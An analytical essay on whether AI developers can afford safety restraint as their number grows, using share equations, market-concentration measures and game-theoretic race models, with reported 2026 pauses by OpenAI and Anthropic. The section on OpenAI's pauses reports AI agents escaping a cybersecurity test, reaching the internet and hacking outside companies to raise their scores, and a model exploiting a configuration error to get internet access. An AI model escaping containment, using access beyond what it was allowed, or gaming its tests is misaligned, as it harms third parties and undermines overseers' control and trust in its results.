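# How the number of frontier AI developers affects whether any of them can afford restraint

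## Restraint, selection and how to count frontier actors

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. Many researchers worry that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because its developer loses control of it. A developer that shares this worry may want to slow down, withhold a finished model or switch one off. If its rivals carry on, they may overtake it, and if this happens often enough, the field will be led by developers that do not stop.

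The strength of this pressure may depend on the number of developers. One common claim is that a few leading companies can escape it by agreeing to hold back together. Another is that escape is nearly impossible, because cheap copying, downloadable models and national AI projects keep adding actors who could carry on if others held back. Testing either claim requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

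*Restraint* here means slowing, pausing, withholding or switching off an AI system for safety reasons when continuing would be profitable. A company that delays a model because it has run out of chips is not exercising restraint, and neither is one that closes a product nobody buys. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has limited a release because of safety, scarce capacity or marketing. In September 2026, for example, Google offered its model Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

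### The share equation

*Selection against restraint* is the process by which actors that hold back lose share, money or influence to actors that do not. The term borrows from evolutionary biology, and the simplest way to write the process down comes from there too. Let s be one developer's share of the field, g its growth rate over some period, and G the average growth rate of all developers, with each developer counting in proportion to its share. At the end of the period the developer's share is

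new share = s × (1 + g) / (1 + G)

A developer's share, s, grows when g exceeds G and shrinks when g is below G. Game theorists call the continuous version the replicator equation, in which the share changes at the rate s × (g − G). The share can be of revenue, users or computing power, and a developer can gain on one measure while losing on another.

Suppose four developers each hold 25% of the field. Over a year, three of them double in size while the fourth pauses and stays the same size. The field grows by 75%, so the fourth developer's share falls to 25% / 1.75, or 14.3%, and each rival's rises to 28.6%. The fourth developer has lost 43% of its share without shrinking, and it is now half the size of each rival. After three such years it would hold 4% of the field.

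The *strength of selection* is the fraction of its share an actor loses, relative to its rivals, by holding back for a given time. It is one half per year in the example, which uses doubling to keep the arithmetic simple. The real figure for AI developers has to be estimated from evidence.

Shares in the industry do move this fast, and for reasons unrelated to safety. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualised revenue at the end of 2025 at $9 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. By August 2026 Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion and OpenAI had passed $40 billion. OpenAI had roughly doubled its revenue in eight months, yet its share of the pair's total had fallen from about 70% to about 38%. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives $81 billion for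 Anthropic in November. A company can double its revenue in eight months and still lose ground, so a developer need only go somewhat slower than the others to feel selection.

The equation yields selection against restraint only if developers differ in their willingness to hold back and those differences persist. A cautious company that is losing customers may drop its caution instead of shrinking. The field then still loses its restraint, and much sooner than it would through changes in developers' shares alone.

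### Stopping alone and stopping together

If all four developers pause in the same year, average growth is zero and each keeps its 25% share. Actors that adopt *joint restraint*, whether by agreement or by mutual expectation, give up money they might have earned but lose no share. An actor that exercises *lone restraint* while its rivals remain free to continue bears the whole penalty.

So the number of actors could change both the penalty for stopping alone and the chance of stopping together. Discussions of "race dynamics" tend to conflate these effects, and the arithmetic gives some reason to separate them. If the lone pauser is one of twenty equal developers instead of four, and all its rivals still double, it loses 49% of its share instead of 43%. It still ends the year half the size of each rival. The number of rivals by itself barely changes the penalty. Extra rivals raise it much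 only if they make the others grow faster or make customers readier to leave.

The number of developers affects an agreement more directly, since a pact among twenty needs the consent of sixteen more parties than a pact among four. A single *holdout*, an actor that will continue whatever the others do, also brings the penalty back. If three of the four developers pause and the fourth doubles, each of the three falls from 25% to 20% and the holdout rises to 40%. Each pauser loses less of its share than it would have lost by stopping alone, but in both cases it ends up with half the holdout's share.

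### Pausing development and switching off a running system

Different forms of restraint require a developer to give up quite different things. A developer that pauses development stops training its next model but keeps selling its current one, whereas switching off a deployed system cuts off the customers using it that day.

Figures for OpenAI give a rough idea of the difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that about half of the company's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and half to *inference*, which means running finished models for users. Inference served around a billion people. A halt to research and training would have left that service and its income in place at first, with losses coming later as rivals released better models. Switching off the deployed models would have stopped the income immediately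 but let research continue. In the share equation, a pause lowers g, whereas a switch-off lowers s directly. The drop in s is smaller if the developer can move its customers to an older model that it still trusts.

Withholding a finished model falls between these cases. The developer forgoes sales, but it can still use the model internally, including to develop the next one.

Most of the evidence on competition and restraint concerns the pace of development, such as how quickly rivals catch up, what makes them speed up, and whether they can agree to slow down. Hardly any of it measures what a company loses by shutting down a system that people already rely on. Findings about pausing development apply to shutdowns only if they do not depend on the company continuing to earn money from its existing product.

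### Three meanings of "more actors"

A *frontier actor* is a company or state that can use its own resources to train a model close to the most capable in existence. Rented computers count as its own resources, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Each new frontier actor adds one more organisation that can keep developing AI when all the others have stopped.

A *follower* is a developer behind the frontier that advances partly by copying the leaders. One way to copy is *distillation*, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to gain much of its ability cheaply. The number of followers can grow without adding any developer that could advance the frontier alone. If the leaders pause, followers gain on them for a while and then run short of better models to copy.

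Other actors hold *open weights*, the parameters of a trained model that its developer has released for anyone to download, run and modify. There may be thousands of these people and organisations, and they need never train a large model themselves. They would keep their models if the leading developers paused, because no one can recall the released files. They can also do real damage with these models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM 5.3, one of the strongest models with released weights, and the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

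How far behind these groups are depends on the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. On a broader index that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best open-weight models 32 points and the leading model 58. The claim that "there are now dozens of AI developers" could refer to any of these groups, and its consequences for restraint differ for each.

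### The effective number

A plain count also treats a giant and a start-up as equals. The *effective number* corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

With four equal developers, the sum of squared shares is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and its inverse, the effective number of developers, is 4. When shares are unequal, the effective number is always lower than the plain count. Competition authorities call the sum of squares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and political scientists use its inverse to measure the effective number of parties in a parliament.

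In a hypothetical market of 47 developers, the largest five hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 8% and 5%, and the other 42 split the remaining 7% equally. The squared shares of the largest five add up to 0.2539, and those of the other 42 add about 0.0001. The effective number of developers is 1 divided by the total, or 3.9. It would still be 3.9 if twenty more small developers joined and took their business from the 42.

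The real count behind that example comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks, such as reasoning and coding, at 9 in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The brief still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, and points to high entry costs. Both findings can hold because the number of developers can grow while a few large ones keep most of the market. The OECD also notes that market share data are hard to obtain, so nobody can convert the 47 into an effective number with any precision.

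A narrower OECD count covers developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price. That group grew from 2 to 8 over three years, and developers tend to stay in it for only a few months. Eight probably overstates the number of frontier actors, because a cheap model of middling ability can qualify. The OECD credits open-source development with lowering the cost of entry, but new entrants do not always become lasting independent rivals. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that start-up activity is lively but large incumbents frequently buy the newcomers.

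The effective number is a sensible guide to where a pausing developer's customers would go, since most of them would go to the large rivals. But it doesn't reliably show whether an agreement will hold, because a company with 2% of the market barely changes the effective number, yet can undo a pact among all the others if it can train a frontier model and refuses to stop. Market share is also close to irrelevant for harm done with downloaded weights.

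### Who leads in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led Artificial Analysis' index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above the company's previous best (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

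Other rankings order the models differently, but first place still goes to one of the same three companies. Claude Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of professional tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and law. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places in the week to 22 November on Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth there, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 22nd. Arena measures which answers people like, which is weaker evidence of who could train the next frontier model.

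The order among the three changes within weeks. On 27 October Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places between them. Google took the lead a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but by 18 November its best model was third. Had Anthropic released nothing after Opus 5.5, it would have fallen from first to third among developers in about three weeks. However, a drop in rank over a few index points does not translate directly into lost customers. Google had gone more than seven months without a new top-tier model before Argon put it back in the leading group. It was presumably training models all that time, so its return is little evidence of whether a company could recover from a true pause.

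The lead changes more often than the distribution of computing power, so the distribution better indicates which developers can keep competing. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five large American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
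| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The effective number for these five is 4.5. The ranges are wide, but the figure is still 3.6 with Google at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs. Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, therefore have the means to be frontier actors even when their models trail. The estimate leaves out every Chinese developer. Including them would raise the number, though perhaps not by much, since 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, by Epoch AI's count.

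Counting chip owners gives a different list. Epoch AI calculates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Three of those five do not appear in the table, and they rent capacity to companies that do. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. If the present leaders stopped, some of it could in principle go to a newcomer, and the chip owners would have a large say in whether it did.

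## What one developer loses by stopping alone

In the four-developer example, the developer that paused fell to half its rivals' size within a year because they were assumed to double in that time. Estimating how much a developer would lose in a real pause requires knowing how much the market rewards being early. The economist Li Gan gives a figure for this reward in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), using a model of competing AI companies, or labs.

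### A race for a prize

Each lab in the model splits its computing power between research that makes its models more capable, safety research, and service to customers. The race begins once AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that spends half its computing power on capability research gets from start to finish in 18 months. In Gan's main case, slower labs are safer because safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

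If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize. An early lab is likelier to win but cannot be sure of it, since customers may switch to a better model that comes later. Gan writes the chance as

chance of winning = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

where T is the month in which a lab finishes. The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for *contest sensitivity*, or how strongly the chance of winning the market depends on arriving earlier than rivals. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month's head start improves the odds by about 8% and a year's multiplies them by about 2.5. Only the differences between dates count. If every lab finishes a year later, nobody's chances change, just as nobody's share changed when all four developers paused together.

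Each lab also has some value that it keeps whether or not it wins, worth a third of the prize in Gan's main case. It chooses the research share that maximises

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning + other value)

### Finishing a year late

Suppose N equal labs would have finished together, but one of them pauses and finishes m months after the rest. Its chance of winning drops from 1/N to

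d / (d + N − 1), where d = e^(−κm)

With Gan's κ and a 12-month delay, d is 0.41. The table below uses his formula but does not appear in his paper. Its last column shows how much of its expected value (the prize times the chance of winning, plus the other value) the lab loses if no catastrophe happens.

| Number of equal labs | Chance if all finish together | Chance if one finishes a year late | Fraction of its chance lost | Fraction of its expected value lost |
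|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 9% | 54% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 57% | 13% |

The penalty, which is the fraction of its chance that a late lab loses, rises noticeably with the first few rivals and then slowly approaches a limit of 59%. There is a limit because the late lab's odds against each rival fall by the same factor however many rivals there are. For any value of κ, the penalty with unlimited rivals is less than twice the penalty with one. The share equation gave the same pattern because it has the same form. Setting d to one half in Gan's formula reproduces the four-developer example.

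The loss in expected value, by contrast, shrinks as the number of labs grows. A lab with nine equal rivals has only a small expected share of the prize, so most of its expected value is what it keeps even if it stops. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the value a lab keeps stays the same as more labs join. In a crowded market that value would probably shrink too, and the loss would then be closer to the fraction in the fourth column.

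A 12-month pause also delays a lab by less than 12 months. Gan assumes that a lab's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months while its capability research is paused, so the lab restarts with far more computing power. By his equations, a 12-month pause at the very start of the race delays the finish by only about 5 months. With three equal labs, the pausing lab's chance of winning then falls from 33% to 25%, instead of to 17% as it would with a full 12-month delay. The same pause begun 15 months in, when capability is about halfway up Gan's scale, delays the finish by between 10 and 11 months. He places three quarters of the danger after that point, so a lab has the most reason to pause when pausing would set it back the most. The lab must also be able to keep paying for new chips during the pause, which investors might not allow.

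### Where the factor of 2.5 comes from

Nobody has measured κ, which represents how much the market rewards speed. Gan assumes that three labs each put half their computing power into capability research even though racing at that speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then calculates how large κ would have to be for self-interested labs to behave that way. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the whole calibration as a scenario.

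The loss depends heavily on the assumed danger. Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe with labs racing just as hard. When the danger is lower, a smaller reward is enough to explain the same racing, and his figures for that case imply a κ of about 0.01. A year's head start then improves a lab's odds by only 12%, and one of three equal labs that finishes a year late loses 8% of its chance of winning instead of 49%. The loss also depends on the size of the prize, because the fit fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value. If that share were a quarter instead of half and the danger were 75%, a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds by six.

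The figure of 2.5 is a weak forecast. It is large because Gan infers a strong incentive from labs' readiness to run a terrible risk. If the people running the labs think the risk is much smaller, or misjudge it, they could race just as hard for a much smaller reward. The relationship between the penalty and the number of labs is more reliable, since it follows from the form of the contest and holds for any κ.

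### How rivals respond

The calculation so far holds the rivals' speed fixed. In the model, a lab's restraint raises every rival's chance of winning, and this pulls the rivals in two directions. With three or more equal labs, each starts with a chance below one half, and an extra month of head start adds most to a lab's chance when that chance is exactly one half. A rival that has just moved closer to one half therefore gains more from speed. But it also expects more of the prize, which a catastrophe would destroy, so it has more reason to be careful. Starting from equal positions, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if

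prize / other value > N(N − 2)

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the ratio of the prize's value to a lab's other value is above a threshold. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. Below it, the rivals speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows a little. A lab that hopes to set an example therefore has a better chance of being followed in a small field, at least for small steps. Gan's main case has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small step there draws no response.

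A large step by one lab does draw a response from the other two, because once that lab has nearly dropped out, they are close to a two-lab race. Gan compares one lab's restraint with a *common rule*, which sets the same research share for all three. Without restraint, each lab spends 50% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The last column is calculated from his formulas.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Restrained lab's chance of winning |
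|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A share of 0.06% would maximise the three labs' combined payoff, and it is close to a standstill. A lab that adopts it alone takes 69 months to finish, while its rivals take about 20. That lab gives up nearly all its chance of the prize, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, compared with 69 if the rule bound all three labs. About 14 of those 18 points come from the lab's own restraint and 4 from its rivals' response. In all three rows, one lab acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would.

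A lab that pauses alone can reduce the danger much less when it has many rivals. Gan assigns each lab an equal part of the industry's hazard, so a lab with one rival controls half of it and a lab with nine rivals controls a tenth. Suppose the danger at full speed is 75% in both cases and the rivals do not change pace. A lab that removed its own part entirely would cut the danger to 50% if it had one rival, and to about 71% if it had nine. Going from one rival to nine also raises the pausing lab's penalty by about a third, from 42% of its chance to 57%, while the reduction in danger falls from 25 percentage points to about 4. A lab might still accept the penalty if it thought its own systems were unusually dangerous, but a model of identical labs cannot represent that case.

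The model also assumes that each lab picks one research share at the start and keeps it, so no lab can pause for a month, watch its rivals and restart. The payoff leaves out income from customers, so the results give no estimate of what a switch-off would cost.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to improve their test scores, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs.

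On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training experiments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

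OpenAI added a further restriction on 7 August. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. The two-week halt was over by 18 August, when the company described these events publicly in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many tasks involving Astra were still on hold.

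OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and said the model came from its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date in advance, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the model. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

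The second pause came the same month, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline setting and how the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out of it.

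It is debatable how far this counts as restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July breach had forced the company to pause. A company whose agents have compromised its own research systems has to make repairs even if it isn't worried about catastrophe. Slowing Astra fits the definition better, because OpenAI acted on a test result before that model had done any known harm.

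### What the pauses cost OpenAI

In its August account, OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much it had spent. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. That computing power is still needed after training resumes.

OpenAI's records of how it used its chips are the best evidence on lost work. In the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing power going to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, and OpenAI concluded that the total had hardly changed. Its percentages imply a fall of about 2%. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although the company had more computing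 power by then and coding agents were doing more of the work.

These figures come from OpenAI and cover one kind of training. They do not show whether the substitute work was as valuable as the work it replaced, but they suggest that a company loses much less by stopping work on one model than by stopping all research. The substitution also weakens the safety case for such a pause, because the company keeps using the chips to improve other models. The earlier drop, after 20 July, was closer to a real loss of output, but OpenAI has not said how much research it lost.

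The pauses did not clearly cause any visible loss of market position. OpenAI's finance chief called Astra the world's most intelligent model on 8 September (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). A company preparing to sell shares to the public has reasons to make that claim, but independent tests still ranked a later version of Astra second in November. OpenAI did lose ground to Anthropic in revenue during 2026, but most of that shift had happened by August, too early for a pause that began in late July to explain it.

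Gan's formula shows why a real loss would be hard to detect. If OpenAI had been one of three equal labs and finished two weeks late, its chance of winning would have fallen from 33.3% to 32.6%. If it had lost every day from 20 July to 1 October, its chance would still have been 29%. The case therefore fits both Gan's main calibration and a much weaker contest. It does show that a leading developer can stop part of its training for a few weeks and remain among the leaders, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

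It is also unclear whether OpenAI paused alone. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents involving its own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives no exact dates, but the two companies' restrictions probably overlapped. If so, OpenAI's closest rival was not gaining on it at full speed. Anthropic's pause is poor evidence that one lab's restraint persuades another, because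 Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with.

Pausing may have helped OpenAI keep researchers, a benefit the contest formula omits. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Nobody has counted how many stayed because of it. But rival labs are eager to hire such researchers, so a developer that refuses to slow down can also lose ground to them.

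## How added rivals change the pressure to race

How much a lab loses by pausing alone depends on how fast the other labs are going, and the number of labs may itself affect that speed. A lab with many rivals might take more risks because someone else is likely to get there first, or fewer because a small gain in speed is unlikely to beat a large field. Economists and game theorists have built models that produce each result. The results differ mainly because the modelers make different assumptions about what a newcomer brings and how much of the danger each lab treats as its own.

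### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later papers on AI races usually cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

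A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to it, so it gains ε × e × s / μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

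s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

The number of teams affects a team's choice only by changing the risk that its own carelessness will cause a disaster. That can happen only if the team wins, and in a field of ten it wins one race in ten, but carelessness gives it the same advantage as in a field of two. With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. If enmity is only one half, two teams take full precautions, but five still face a 60% chance of disaster.

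More teams also raise the danger when everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and it drops just enough precautions to deter the runner-up from recklessly trying to overtake it. It drops more when its lead is smaller. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. With μ and e equal to 1 again, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

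Extra teams can make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Weak teams then take risks that strong teams have less need to take, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With an enmity of one half and μ equal to 5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3.0% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. With μ equal to 1, more teams are again more dangerous, and the chance is 56% for two teams and 72% for five. At that level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only once the chance of disaster is down to about 5%, so the exception offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the danger is large.

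AI companies know a lot about each other's released models but much less about those still in training, so they fall somewhere between these cases. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is harder to accept, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 while the race was still under way.

### What it takes to make a lab wait a month

In Gan's model, every lab poses a danger throughout the race. He calculates how much safer a one-month delay would have to make the world for a self-interested lab to accept it.

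Let V be the amount by which the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard added up over the whole race, falls if every lab takes a month longer. Each of N equal labs produces 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that waits alone reduces it by V/N. Waiting costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because it receives everything a month later. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize by about κ(N − 1)/N², where κ is contest sensitivity. As a fraction of everything the lab expects to receive, that loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π has nothing to do with circles: it is the prize's share of the industry's total value, or

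π = prize / (prize + N × other value)

The lab accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives what Gan calls the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule the condition is just V ≥ r, because no lab's odds of winning change and the labs together bear the whole hazard. Both parts of the racing hurdle, Nr and κ(N − 1)π, grow with N. The first grows because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger it creates, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's main case, a month is worth more when labs are moving faster, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

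The table uses his main case, in which r is 0.25% a month. The hurdle for five labs comes from his formula.

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
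| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures follow from scenario inputs and are not estimates. Gan fitted κ to the three-lab row, which is an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. The danger stops rising at four labs because each lab reserves 5% of its computing power for safety research, which leaves at most 95% for other uses.

The formula implies that a single lab would behave as if under the common rule, so most of the increase in danger comes with the first competitor. A third lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and a fourth raises it by another 6. The reward for speed, κ, matters about as much as the number of labs over this range. If κ were half as large, three labs would spend 8% on research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly below the figure for two labs at the original κ. With three labs, doubling κ has the same effect as adding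 a fourth.

Gan also separates two reasons why labs race, which are that speed helps a lab win the prize and that each lab bears only part of the hazard from its own research. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, three labs would spend 0.33% on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If speed still counted but each lab bore all of its own hazard, they would spend 3.1% and the chance would be 33%. With both reasons present, they spend 50% and the chance is 75%. The reasons reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of its danger accepts three times as much of it for any given gain.

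Much therefore depends on the assumption that each lab produces 1/N of the hazard. It implies that the other three labs become safer when a fourth joins, which seems odd if the danger comes from what each lab's own systems might do. Gan also tries assuming that a lab is equally dangerous however many others there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, extra rivals make each lab slow down a little.

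Adding labs still makes the world more dangerous, even if it weakens the incentive to race, because there are more sources of danger. In this version, five labs have the same hurdle as two, so they go at the same speed, but together they produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total danger keeps rising as labs are added.

### When two rivals are the worst case

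Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded instead that, under a condition he considers mild, the incentive to be reckless is greatest with two rivals and falls with each one added.

Each player in his model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A player who is more cautious than the rest becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so all players end up with the same restrictions.

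A player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for surviving without the prize and v for winning it, so v measures the value of the prize relative to survival. A player with v = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for the prize or a catastrophe. Polborn expects almost everyone to refuse that bet, which would put v below 1.

How strongly a player is tempted to go slightly beyond the others, compared with what that player could lose, is proportional to

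v(N − 1) / (N(N + v))

Some values show where this pressure is highest.

| Players | v = 0.1 | v = 1 | v = 3 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.321 | 0.536 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.450 |

Two players are the worst case when v is below 1. Two and three players tie for worst when v is 1. Three players are worse than two when v is 3, and four players are the worst case when v is 10.

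The pressure to race falls in a large field because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the outcome, while dying is just as bad for a player whether one rival dies too or nine do. But when the prize, v, is large, much of what a player would lose in a catastrophe is its expected winnings. These shrink as rivals join, so at first each player has less to lose.

In one of Polborn's examples, the danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. If a 1% gain in strength improves a player's odds by 3% and v is 0.1, his formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If v is 3, the chance is 47% with two players, 50% with three and 38% with ten.

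If v is the prize divided by a lab's other value, the expression for pressure is the same as the contest part of Gan's hurdle in the version where each lab's hazard is fixed. Gan's main version multiplies this expression by N, because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger, and the product always rises with N. The two economists' opposite findings therefore depend on whether having more rivals makes a developer feel less responsible for a catastrophe or makes it less likely to cause one.

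They also assume different stakes. Gan's ratio of 3 compares commercial values. A company that would go bankrupt without the prize has very little other value, so for its shareholders the ratio could be much higher than 3. For an executive who expects that a catastrophe would kill them, it is probably below 1. Which ratio better describes a real lab's decision depends partly on who makes it.

The peak in the table falls near the point where N(N − 2) equals v, which is also the threshold at which the labs in Gan's model stop responding to a rival's slight slowdown by slowing down too. Past the peak, an extra rival reduces the pressure on each lab, but this doesn't help a lab that wants to lead by example, because the others speed up if it slows down slightly.

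Polborn's result is also limited to the safest equilibrium, meaning the safest set of choices in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because a single cautious player can't reduce the danger. There is no guarantee that players would settle on the safer equilibrium.

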